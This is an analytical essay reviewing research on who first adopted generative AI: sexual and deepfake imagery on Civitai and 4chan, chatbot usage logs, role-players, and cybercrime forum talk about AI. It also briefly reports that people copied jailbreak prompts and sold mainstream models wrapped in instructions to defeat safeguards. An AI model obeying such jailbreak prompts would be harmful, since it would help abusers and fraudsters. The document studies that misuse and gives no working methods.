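Wagner and Cetinic collected the records of more than 40 million images posted on Civitai between November 2022 and December 2024. The site gives each image one of five ratings, modelled on film ratings, and they count every image above the mildest rating as NSFW ("not safe for work"). By that measure, the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

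| Month | Images above the mildest rating | Images with the mildest rating | NSFW share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 419 | 3,032 | 12% |
| January 2023 | 11,051 | 15,738 | 41% |
| February 2023 | 33,907 | 32,009 | 51% |
| September 2023 | 176,758 | 162,447 | 52% |
| June 2024 | 2,358,802 | 609,531 | 79% |
| December 2024 | 4,405,664 | 1,134,109 | 80% |

The 80% includes images that aren't pornographic. Civitai's second rating, PG-13, covers revealing clothes, violence and light gore, so an image of a woman in a bikini or a bloody sword fight counts as NSFW. *Civiverse*, an earlier paper from the same team (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024), describes its figures as the share of content "rated above PG13", which would exclude PG-13 images. But its monthly percentages match the later ones, which include PG-13.

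Other measures give very different levels. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, studied 2.7 million images posted up to mid-December 2023 and found that 72% had tags they classed as NSFW, including "sexy attire". The site's own ratings put about 53% of images from that period above the mildest level. Wei and colleagues also ran the prompts for 1.5 million of the images through OpenAI's moderation software, which flagged 27%. Because the level depends so much on the measure, the change over time in any one measure is more informative, provided that the measure itself stayed the same.

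The share rose from 12% to 51% in the site's first three months, stayed near half until September 2023, climbed to 79% by June 2024, and then levelled off. The 12% figure deserves little weight because it is based on only 3,451 pictures, and a few very active users could have determined the mix.

On Civitai, the NSFW share of images started low and rose between January 2023 and December 2024. The number of NSFW images grew about 400-fold, compared with 72-fold for mild images. If sexual users had come first and everyone else had followed, the share would have started high and fallen, as the illegal share of bitcoin payments did.

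Sexual users were already there in the first month, and within three months they were making half the pictures. That is close to the order the tool's attributes predicted, with hobbyists first and sexual use soon after.

Civitai's users also probably did not form two separate groups. Wei and colleagues found that among people who had posted at least three images, 95% had posted at least one tagged NSFW and 30% had posted only NSFW-tagged images, so most had posted both kinds. The NSFW share could therefore have risen without any new users, if existing users had changed what they made.

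The people who built the tools had different interests from the people who used them. On Civitai, 65% of the models featured characters from cartoons, games and other entertainment, and only 17% had sexual tags. More than half of the active model builders had made no sexual or deepfake models. A developer who watched only what hobbyists were building would have expected the site to contain mostly cartoon characters. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of the images Civitai marked as NSFW came from models with no known NSFW label, so people made sexual images mostly with general-purpose models.

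### Testing the explanations

Too few other users left the site to explain the rising share. From September 2023 to June 2024, when the share rose fastest, the number of mild images almost quadrupled. Some users may well have left, as Wagner and Cetinic argue that the site became increasingly hostile to some of them, especially women.

However, image counts are an imperfect measure of how many people use a platform. Civitai's monthly visitors rose from about 10 million in November 2023 to 12 or 13 million a year later, while the number of images posted each month rose ninefold. Most of the growth in images therefore came from more images per visitor. A few very active people may account for much of that growth, as with Minitel's traffic.

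De Rosa Palmini and colleagues suggest that some people turn to Civitai because services such as DALL·E and Adobe Firefly restrict sexual pictures. Prompts on Civitai scored an average of 0.286 for NSFW content on a scale from 0 to 1, about 40 times the average on Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The average on Stable Diffusion's own Discord server was even lower than Midjourney's.

Sorting of this kind can easily explain why a high share of Civitai's pictures were sexual. It can explain why that share rose only if people looking for sexual pictures kept arriving faster than everyone else, which is plausible for a site whose reputation was spreading. Nobody has tracked individual users across services to check. If sorting is the main explanation, the sexual share of all AI-made pictures could have been falling while Civitai's rose.

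Better models and adapters may also have encouraged people to make more sexual pictures. A new open-weight image model released in August 2024 provides a rough test. It quickly became popular, but Civitai's NSFW share was 79% in June and 80% in December, so the release made little difference to the overall mix. Better models and adapters could still explain the earlier rise. Wagner and Cetinic's records list the models behind many of the images, so a researcher could check whether the share also rose among pictures made with the same model.

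The last possibility is that Civitai began rating similar images more strictly. It rates images with Amazon's image-recognition software, other automatic classifiers and human reviewers, and stricter settings could have moved many images from the mildest rating to the second. To explain the whole rise between September 2023 and June 2024, about 800,000 of the three million images posted that June would have had to qualify for the mildest rating under the earlier settings.

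Paid requests on Civitai provide a partial check. Users can offer a reward, called a bounty, to whoever makes the image, model or adapter they want. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. They set the threshold for NSFW content one rating higher than Wagner and Cetinic did, which excluded bikinis but still included partial nudity. By that standard, 43% of requests were NSFW, or 48% including requests whose wording asked for such material. The weekly share had passed 50% by September 2024 and kept rising.

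Stricter rating at every level could have caused that second rise, because Ghosh and colleagues also relied on Civitai's labels, but a change only at the boundary between the two mildest ratings could not have. They counted a request as NSFW if even one of its example pictures was labelled NSFW, which raises the share of requests counted. For comparison, they also tried OpenAI's moderation software, which flagged sex, violence or self-harm in 31% of the requests that had pictures.

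So departures explain little of the rise, and changed labels probably explain only part of it. Sorting and a change in what existing users chose to post are both still strong possible explanations. Wei and colleagues found that NSFW images received 63% more favourites and 53% more in tips than other images, which gave existing users a reason to post more of them.

### Models of real people

A rising share of sexual content does not necessarily mean a rising share of harm. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests, under 7% of the total, for pictures of real people or for tools to make them. Of these, 290 concerned women and only 24 were openly sexual. But Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so requesters had good reason to hide their intentions, and 24 is best read as a minimum.

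In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "celebrity", nearly all of them for producing lifelike pictures of a particular person. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,100 deepfake models the researchers examined more closely from Civitai and a second site, 96% depicted women.

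People ran the downloaded models on their own computers, so what they did with them is unknown. About 14% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy", which suggests that some were meant for sexual images. The ban gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags, so the tag may miss other models made for that purpose. Wei and colleagues found that models of real people were less popular than others on Civitai itself, making up about 16% of models but producing 5% of images.

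The first celebrity model appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened, and by December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 a month. Yet the share of Civitai's models made to imitate real people hardly changed. Wei and colleagues put it at 15.5% in December 2023. Just over a year later, Wagner and Cetinic found 15.3% among adapters, which made up nearly all the models. Over the same period, the number of models imitating real people rose from about 13,500 to 33,800, so tracking only the share would have missed a 2.5-fold increase in supply.

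Adapters designed to imitate real people can spread quickly on a new model. Hawkins and colleagues tracked the adapters people made on Civitai for the model released in August 2024. The proportion designed to imitate real people rose steadily, reaching 44% in December, compared with 11% among widely used adapters for the older Stable Diffusion models. The new model was easier to adapt. Many people also already knew how to make adapters when it was released, so the pattern in its first months may reflect an experienced community changing tools more than a new group of users discovering a capability.

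That community was fairly small. All of the celebrity models came from about 2,800 people. Half of them had uploaded only one model, while a single person had uploaded 975.

### From celebrities to classmates

Nearly all the victims on Reddit and MrDeepFakes were famous, but most of those on 4chan in 2026 were not. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected the posts on 4chan's adult request board from 27 January to 8 March and identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people. Private individuals were the targets in 55.8% of them, and 74.8% of the nearly 17,000 requests asked for pictures of people who were not celebrities.

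Cui and colleagues contrast the 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier studies and conclude that the targets have shifted. Much of the gap may come from comparing different sites. MrDeepFakes allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, which partly explains its low figure. 4chan's board has no such rule, and its posts show what people request rather than what makers choose to publish in a gallery.

The pattern on 4chan also predates 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the same board, dated November 2024 to September 2025, and judged that 86% asked for AI-made fakes. Most of these requests seemed to concern private people, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. Before AI tools were common, people posted similar requests there for anyone skilled with photo-editing software. We cannot say when the shift happened or how large it was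 until somebody measures one site over several years.

The 55.8% is also approximate. The software that separated celebrities from everyone else classified 88 of 100 test images correctly, and it would have counted a minor celebrity it failed to recognise as a private person. Such errors matter less for the requests figure because it is well above half.

Some shift toward private people is still likely, because newer programs need far fewer pictures of their target. Older programs needed many, and it is mainly famous people who have that many online. Consistent with this explanation, private people were the targets of 60% of videos on 4chan and 53% of still images. Makers usually produce the videos from a single picture.

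A few skilled people supplied much of the material, and the people requesting it did not have to learn anything. Cui and colleagues identified 61 regular makers who used a consistent name and together posted a fifth of all the items. One of them posted 780 items in six weeks. Seventeen of the 61 also gave other users technical advice.

Only 22.6% of the requests received a picture that the researchers could match to them. The true figure is probably higher, since the matching depended on recognising faces, but much of the demand went unmet. The shortage of people willing to make the pictures was a bottleneck in the six-stage framework. Once requesters can make the pictures themselves, as people did with Grok's image editing on X in December 2025, the number of victims can rise sharply even if no more people become interested.

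New models were used alongside old ones on 4chan. Cui and colleagues used commercial detection software to guess which model had made each fully synthetic image. A family of models from 2022 still accounted for about 42% of these images, and the popular model from August 2024 for 15%. Video had grown to a third of all items, and a single family of open-weight models had made two-thirds of the videos.

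Models remained available after they were taken off their original site. Users of the board had shared links to 1,451 models for sexual pictures, nearly all through one archive. About 63% of the models in that archive had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available.

### Images of children

Sexual images of children are illegal, so the people who make them rarely post them on sites like Civitai, and public platforms show little of this activity. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for making such images, and that it removes another five to ten models a month. They found no models for lifelike pictures of children when they searched the site themselves. Wagner and Cetinic, however, found terms for sexualised drawings of children in the training captions of 5.6% of the popular models whose captions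 they could read.

By January 2024, the news site 404 Media had reported on leaked documents in which an AI platform's images "could be categorized as child pornography". The images were older than the report, so this use began less than 17 months after the release of Stable Diffusion, a capable open-weight model. In March 2026, The Guardian reported that the amount of AI-made child abuse imagery found online had surged in 2025, in its coverage of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed. Better searching may explain some of the rise, but if most of it was real, the surge came about three years after the model's release, and the first offenders had been active for at least a year by then.

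## What chat logs and surveys show about ordinary users

Civitai and the deepfake forums attract people who already know what they want to make. Far more people use general chatbots, and testing whether illicit users come first requires comparing them with this larger group. Chatbot companies keep records of conversations, so researchers know a good deal about what ordinary users do, at least once a product has been out for a year or two.

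### From men in technology to everyone else

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. OpenAI doesn't ask users their sex, so the economists compared first names with lists of typically masculine and feminine ones, and left out names that could be either. Quartz reports that about 80% of the users they could classify at ChatGPT's release had masculine names. "Early adopters were mostly men in tech," Chatterji said in Duke Fuqua's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*. The share with masculine names was 63% in January 2024 and 48% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*.

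The early users were also young. Among those who gave their age, adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages in the study. Older people have been catching up since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose in almost every country over the following year, by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. Poorer countries are catching up too. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though a country that starts near zero can have a high growth rate with few new users.

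Claude, a rival chatbot made by Anthropic, has followed the same path more slowly. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, describes the early adopters as highly technical and the newest users as bringing tasks from lower-paid work (Anthropic, 2026). The company also surveyed about 9,700 users that spring. Of these, 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The survey leans towards heavy users because Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, but Claude's regular users in 2026 still look a lot like ChatGPT's first users.

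These patterns resemble what Rogers found among farmers, where the innovators were better educated and better connected than their neighbours. Money probably mattered less than it did for farmers buying seed, since anyone with an internet connection could try ChatGPT free. Familiarity with software seems a likelier reason that men working in technology started using it earlier than others, and it would also help criminals who can program.

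### What people asked for

Chatterji and colleagues studied what people wanted from ChatGPT by having a language model sort a sample of messages by topic and by whether they concerned work. They gave the model up to ten earlier messages as context for each one, and no person read any of the messages. Practical guidance, writing and looking things up together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages.

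The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages increased 3.4-fold over that year while other messages increased eightfold, so the falling share of work messages does not mean that people were giving up on ChatGPT at work. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in the work share through December 2025.

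On ChatGPT, where economists could follow the same accounts over time, more than two-thirds of the growth in personal use came from changes among existing users, and the rest from differences between older and newer users. This suggests that people's use of a general tool can change after they adopt it. The finding is useful for interpreting Civitai, where the sexual share of images could have risen because new people arrived or because existing users changed what they made.

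Technical help, including programming, fell from almost 12% of ChatGPT messages to 5% in a year. The number of these messages still more than doubled because total messages grew nearly sixfold. Some programmers had also moved to dedicated coding tools. OpenAI's published figures exclude business accounts and Codex, its own coding tool. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the figures therefore probably underrepresent business and technical uses. Similarly, bitcoin's illegal users disappeared from the bitcoin figures when they moved to Monero.

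Outside researchers have since checked part of this using a separate sample. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (a different paper with the same main title), paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. The researchers recruited through a website that pays for small online tasks, and many participants were students, so the sample includes few salaried office workers. Personal use made up between 55% and 64% of conversations in every country, and coursework was about as common as work. Over three years, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, instead of asking a question or delegating a task, rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more.

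Claude's users lean more towards work. Personal use accounts for about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Explanations are the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Code and other technical work makes up about a sixth, excluding Claude Code, a separate product for programmers.

### The role-players

Role-players are early users who fit neither the picture of the office worker nor that of the criminal. They write stories with a model, which narrates or plays a character while they decide what their own character does. Some of the stories are sexual, but most apparently are not. Role-players should be considered separately because they began using language models years before ChatGPT, and because a developer who grouped them with "illicit users" would misunderstand both groups.

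Role-players' first popular venue was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that Nick Walton, a student in Utah, released in December 2019. A player could type any action, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued the story. In the summer of 2020, Walton's company, Latitude, gave paying players a version that ran on the far more capable GPT-3. OpenAI was then admitting developers to GPT-3 from a waiting list, so these players were among the first members of the public to use it regularly.

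In April 2021 OpenAI discovered that some players were producing sexual stories about children, and Latitude introduced a filter. OpenAI found the stories with a new monitoring system, so the abuse may have begun earlier. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Wired, 2021) reported a security researcher's analysis of 188,000 adventures from four days that month, 31% of which contained words suggesting explicit sex. Word matching is crude, and nobody seems to have made a similar count in 2020, so we can't tell whether sexual play was common from the start or grew over time. Players complained that the filter blocked innocent stories and that staff might read private ones. Some left for NovelAI, a rival that used open-weight models, where OpenAI could no longer see what they did.

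In some ways these players were lead users in von Hippel's sense. The model kept losing track of earlier events in a story, so players pinned notes about characters and places to the text it received. Ordinary chatbots later began storing facts about the user, which meets a similar need. But most people did not come to want role-play itself from a general chatbot. In the ChatGPT study, games and role-play account for only 0.4% of messages. United Nations University highlights this figure to counter the popular belief that people mostly want a companion.

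Use of open-weight models looks very different. The company OpenRouter resells access to more than 300 models through a single account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter's staff and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that passed through open-weight models, and programming another 15% to 20%.

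The researchers never saw the text. Google software assigned topics to about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each, and only for users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. Within role-play, nearly 60% of tokens were tagged as role-playing games and 15.4% as adult content. If that mix also holds for open-weight models alone, about 8% of their tokens were openly sexual. The true figure could well be higher, because a game that turned sexual after the opening would still count as a game, and users who wanted to keep sexual chats private may have declined the discount.

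Role-players also changed suppliers quickly. Proprietary models, which people can use only through a company's service, handled about 70% of role-play tokens on OpenRouter in May 2025 and 42% by late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues think open-weight models appeal to role-players partly because they have fewer content filters.

### Why the figures disagree

Two public collections of conversations add to the confusion. For WildChat, starting in April 2023, researchers offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to let them record and publish the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a website where visitors tried and compared chatbots. The Washington Post classified a random sample of 458 WildChat conversations. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* reports that 21% were creative writing and role-play, 18% homework, 15% work and 7% coding.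 VICE adds that 7% sought sexual content. In a sample of that size, a 7% figure could easily be off by two percentage points either way.

| Source of the logs | Unit counted | Work | Programming | Role-play | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, mid-2025 | messages | 27% | 4% | 0.4%, with games | no figure |
| WildChat sample | conversations | 15% | 7% | 21%, with other creative writing | 7% |
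| OpenRouter, open-weight models, 2025 | tokens | no figure | 15–20% | about 52% | about 8% (estimate) |

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. OpenAI's categories put fiction under writing, so the 0.4% leaves out anyone who asks for a story instead of playing a part in one. Definitions of "work" vary even more. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied OpenAI's categories to WildChat and classed 51% of a sample of American conversations as work, more than three times the Post's figure for the whole collection. Its definition included academic and technical requests, whereas the Post counted homework and coding separately. Adding those to the Post's work category gives 40%.

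Usage shares also depend on the unit counted. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming grew from about 11% of all OpenRouter's tokens to more than 50% by November 2025. Consistent topic tags began only that May, so the change covers only months. But programming requests are three or four times as long as others, because people paste in whole files of code. At that ratio, half of the tokens would come from a quarter or less of the requests. Counting tokens therefore overstates how often people use AI for programming, much as counting hours overstated sex chat on Minitel.

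Even when researchers use the same categories, the people in their samples differ. Ma and colleagues compared 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat with OpenAI's own global figures. Work made up 61.1% of the Australian conversations and 37.3% of OpenAI's. Self-expression, which includes role-play and personal reflection, made up 16.7% and 7.5%, respectively. They suggest that Australians may use ChatGPT differently, but caution that the two samples were not designed for comparison. I would give more weight to that caution. Persian was the second most common language in the Australian conversations, at 11.3%, and self-expression rose from under 10% of conversations in most of 2024 to 60% in June 2025. Both are what I would expect if a few very active people, some perhaps disguising their location, could skew the totals.

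WildChat was likely to attract unusual users because it was free and needed no account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that it may have drawn people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT was banned, and people who wanted to push a model into explicit or forbidden material. People who already subscribed to ChatGPT had no reason to use WildChat for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

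This sorting also appears within a single marketplace, OpenRouter. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude use there, while role-play and casual chat often made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek's Chinese open-weight models. Programming also dominated the use of models from Elon Musk's company xAI for most of 2025. Then in late November xAI offered a model free through some consumer apps, without changing its abilities, and within weeks role-play and academic questions made up a noticeable share of use.

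The sources differ most on sexual text, because providers decide both what users may do and what the public hears about it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent company reports don't mention erotic content. The public chat collections contain plenty of it. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, found that 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation software flagged as toxic were sexual. That is a share of flagged messages, not of all messages, and it reflects the software's criteria for toxicity as much as users' behavior. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, used the same software and found at least one flagged message of any kind in 5% of conversations, which they thought was an undercount. Later cleaning of WildChat removed some of this material, yet *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) still found that erotic and explicit story requests were common.

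Sexual use of chatbots was visible early, but in the one general sample with a direct count, it was just over a quarter as common as homework and coding combined. Nothing in the text data shows a share close to the 80% on Civitai. OpenAI could probably work out whether the true share on ChatGPT is nearer 7% or 1%, but it has not published a figure.

### Workers and their employers

Chat logs cover only people who already use a product, so measuring adoption across the population requires a survey. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. Among those with jobs, 23% had used it for work in the previous week and 9% used it every working day. These weekly and daily figures measure adoption better than the 40%, which includes people who rarely used it. Two years after ChatGPT's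 release, generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer or the internet had at the same age. In a repeat of the survey in August 2025, the overall figure was about 55%.

Early adopters were younger, better educated and better paid than average, and more often men, which matches the logs. At work, adoption was highest among managers and computing staff, but about a fifth of manual workers also used the tools. Rogers's pattern therefore holds in a sample that no AI company selected.

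Firms adopted AI much more slowly. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) uses a regular U.S. Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services. The share using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Information businesses had the highest share, at about 18%, while construction and farming were below 2%.

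Part of the gap between workers and firms comes from how the survey counts firms. Most businesses are tiny, and the headline figure gives a barber's shop the same weight as a bank. The person answering for a firm may also not know what its staff are doing. But the gap fits the prediction that a clerk would use a chatbot on his own phone long before his employer officially adopted one. Businesses can therefore adopt later even while people at work are among the earliest users, so criminals will look quicker when compared with firms than when compared with employees.

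### What the logs leave out

Chat logs record what users asked for but seldom why. A bank and a fraudster might both request a polite letter asking elderly customers to confirm their account details, and a classifier would presumably label both requests as writing for work. The logs also don't record what happened to the letter. To find harm, someone has to connect the conversation with a victim or with other evidence about the account, as developers do in their reports on banned users.

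Those banned users may then disappear from the statistics. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of new accounts and found that after six months people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. It excluded banned users, which is sensible in a study of ordinary customers. The same growth among fraudsters would be worrying, but the data can't show whether it occurs. People who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in any of these datasets.

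Zhao and colleagues found that many of the prompts WildChat users tried in order to get round a model's rules were exact copies of prompts already circulating on social media. A user with no skill could therefore use what a skilled hobbyist had worked out. This kind of copying between groups matters for forecasting, but the simple form of the Bass model does not include it.

The biggest gap in the data is the period just after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's public series on what people use ChatGPT for starts in July 2024, about 20 months after the release, and WildChat started more than four months after it. The donated histories in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study go back to December 2022, but they only cover people who were still using ChatGPT three years later and were willing to let strangers read their chats. They would miss someone who tried to use ChatGPT for fraud that winter, whether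 that person gave up or succeeded.

The first weeks after a launch might be unusually informative. Aubakirova and colleagues found that for a few models, people who started around the launch stayed longer than any later group. About 40% of the first users of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet were still active in the fifth month. They think these users had a problem that no earlier model could solve. Studying who these users were and what problem they had would come close to directly testing who adopts a new capability first.

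The companies can now run one. Anthropic used to base each edition of its index on a single week of conversations, but for the June 2026 edition it sampled continuously. On 14 April, the day before American tax returns were due, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and by 16 April they had dropped sharply. Daily data like this could also show how use of a new model for each purpose changes over its first two weeks, provided that someone had decided beforehand which purposes to count. Outside researchers would need the company's help. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies and Anthropic collected the data for them.

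## What discussion on cybercrime forums shows

Fraudsters disappear from OpenAI's statistics after it bans them, but they can still discuss AI, often on cybercrime forums, where people sell tools, ask for help and boast. The posts are dated, and some are years older than ChatGPT, so researchers can look for when a new tool caught on.

Three studies from 2026 examined discussion of AI on cybercrime forums. Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts, for words such as "AI", "GPT" and "Claude". They found 97,895 threads (opening posts with their replies) started between November 2022 and December 2025, used software to sort them, and read 3,203. Dupont and colleagues sampled 163 threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025 and coded each by hand. *All the Pieces Matter!*, by Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, counted AI terms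 in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026.

### How much talk there is

The figure of 97,895 overstates the interest in AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt", which have many other uses. When Hughes and colleagues used software to group the threads by subject, only 11 of the 122 subjects concerned AI, and none of the 11 ever passed 100 threads a month. Those counts are too low, because the software left many threads ungrouped, including 43.7% of those in six boards devoted to AI. Even if the true counts were double, no AI subject would have passed 200 threads a month across the whole collection.

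On the forum Dread, Sundriyal and colleagues found at least one of their 32 AI terms in 1,102 of about 373,000 posts and comments, or 0.3%. Such posts and comments averaged 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release and 29.1 a month afterwards. They calculated the later average over 35 months, but their data for that period seem to cover 38, which would lower it to about 27.

The increase depends more on the word list than on the arithmetic, because the list includes ChatGPT, Gemini and other products that did not exist in 2019. The count would have risen even if members had only switched from discussing older programs to discussing newer ones. Interest in AI almost certainly grew, but a twentyfold rise in these words does not show that use grew by the same amount.

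These studies also have no comparison group, so we can't tell whether a share of 0.3% means fraudsters talk about AI less than other people do. To find out, we would need to run the same word list over a forum for accountants or motorcyclists.

### Spam before malware

AI topics on CrimeBB became popular at different times. Soon after ChatGPT's release, members were discussing the quality of its writing, how to produce articles automatically, and how chatbots would affect search engines. Threads about reselling OpenAI credit and getting round safeguards became more common a few months later, followed by threads about coding assistants.

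Hughes and colleagues found the clearest uptake in search-engine spam. Spammers build websites, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from the advertisements. Each page earns very little, so they need a lot of them, and a chatbot can turn a bare list of local doctors into hundreds of pages. From 2024, forum members complained that their income was falling, partly because Google had begun to answer questions at the top of the results. Many responded by producing even more pages. Others generated e-books, in schemes that often made only a few hundred dollars a week.

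People who ran networks of fake social media accounts used AI to make the accounts behave more like real users. Some romance scammers used it too. One member wrote in early 2025 that he answered messages in a cloned voice, which helped people trust him, and occasionally made a video call with a swapped face. But other members said that chatbots were easy to spot and that customers had become more suspicious, and some complained of losing victims to AI companions.

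For malware, however, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of a member using AI to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve an attack. When one member posted an AI-assisted method for hiding malware from antivirus software, another mocked it as easy work for a security analyst. Skilled programmers saved time on ordinary code, often in their day jobs. Beginners gained less because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong, and they could already get working scripts ready-made.

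Benoît Dupont and colleagues also saw more promise for AI in fraud than in malware. Dupont told Help Net Security, in *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, that he expected this to continue in the near future because scams pay more readily and individuals have less AI protecting them than organisations do. He called the assessment "very uncertain".

This order of adoption fits the prediction, based on the tool's attributes, that people who can tolerate errors will adopt first. It also fits the six-stage framework, in which most growth occurs in schemes that were already large. Search-engine spam was automated long before ChatGPT, and spammers had a reason to change their methods once the old ones earned less.

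A count of forum threads can be a misleading measure of use, as one result on CrimeBB shows. Discussion of automatic article-writing peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think members may not have lost interest, but instead shared advice until their methods worked and then had little left to ask. If so, use was growing while discussion was shrinking. Thread counts can't settle the question, so it would take other evidence, such as a count of the spam pages themselves.

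### Criminal chatbots

Some sellers offer chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. In 2023 Lin and colleagues studied 212 criminal AI services. According to Hughes and colleagues, Lin's team gained access to the services and used them to write malicious code, fake websites and phishing emails, which are meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money. The team then tested the emails and websites on people recruited online.

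Criminals were selling AI services within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and some of the code worked at a basic level. But the 212 services ran on only eight underlying services, so counting brands would greatly overstate the number of different tools. Models and safeguards have changed so much since 2023 that the study is now mainly historical evidence.

On CrimeBB, WormGPT appeared in fewer than 25 threads at any one time. Many members asked for free access to tools like it, but very few described doing anything useful with them, so the number of sellers may not reflect the number of satisfied customers. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product withdrew it and admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT or a free model. Interest in such products has declined since early 2024.

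By 2025 mainstream chatbots drew slightly more discussion than the criminal brands. Dupont and colleagues found legal AI products in 61 of their threads and criminal ones in 50. Criminal use of mainstream AI accounted for 24.4% of all coded passages, and the market for criminal tools for 22.8%. These gaps are too small to conclude much from, given that the researchers used a search tool to choose the threads. The difference between individual products is clearer. ChatGPT appeared in 32 threads and WormGPT in 13, and 21 of the 27 criminal products appeared only once or twice.

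The two categories also overlap. Help Net Security reports that many criminal products were mainstream models that sellers had renamed and given instructions meant to defeat the safeguards. Customers may not have known they were using a mainstream model.

Safeguards seem to have slowed some criminals down. After late 2024, forum members complained that methods for getting round them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some moved to open-weight models, which they could run privately but which were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even imperfect safeguards add enough cost and trouble to stop many schemes from growing. Late adoption may therefore reflect developers' safeguards as well as criminals' preferences, and misuse could increase if a developer relaxed its safeguards because misuse looked rare.

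### Are criminals followers?

Hughes and colleagues think criminals are better at adapting technology than at inventing it, and conclude that cybercrime follows legitimate industry. New kinds of attack mostly come from universities, security companies and governments. A better coding assistant removes only a small obstacle, because criminal businesses depend more on administration than on technical skill.

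If this is right, criminals should struggle with the same uses of AI that companies still do. The forum data up to December 2025 contain almost no discussion of using AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to set up servers, manage hacked computers or move stolen money. Most companies had not succeeded in automating their work with agents either. Hughes and colleagues expect new criminal markets to appear when companies succeed.

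Some criminals also see themselves as late adopters of AI. In March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, members of Exploit.in, one of the more exclusive forums, asked its administrators for a section on AI. "We are lagging behind, comrades," one wrote, in a thread that Dupont and colleagues quote. The administrators created the section.

Bulk text is an exception. Spammers were discussing automatically generated articles within months of ChatGPT's release, so some were probably using AI before most American businesses, few of which reported using it even in early 2024. The argument is stronger for agents and malware.

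Dupont and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timing. They based most of their codes on Rogers's five stages of deciding about an innovation: a person hears of it, forms an opinion, decides whether to adopt it, puts it to use, and confirms or reverses the decision. They judged that in mid-2025 criminal AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", confined to a small core of innovators. This is a reasonable reading of the conversations, but it doesn't show what percentage of criminals had adopted AI. The researchers coded threads and did not follow people, so they could have missed someone who asked a sceptical question in February and was using AI daily by July.

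### The sexual images left out

Dupont and colleagues excluded discussions of AI pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery. They say these discussions came mainly from low-level hacking forums and seemed peripheral to the spread of innovation in cybercrime, but they acknowledge the harm such images do.

Readers can't use the study to rank sexual uses against fraud or malware, because the researchers removed sexual imagery, which left it with a score of zero. That was one of three exclusions that accounted for most of the reduction from 12,707 search results to 163 threads. If even one in fifty of the discarded threads concerned sexual images, those threads would outnumber the 163 in the study.

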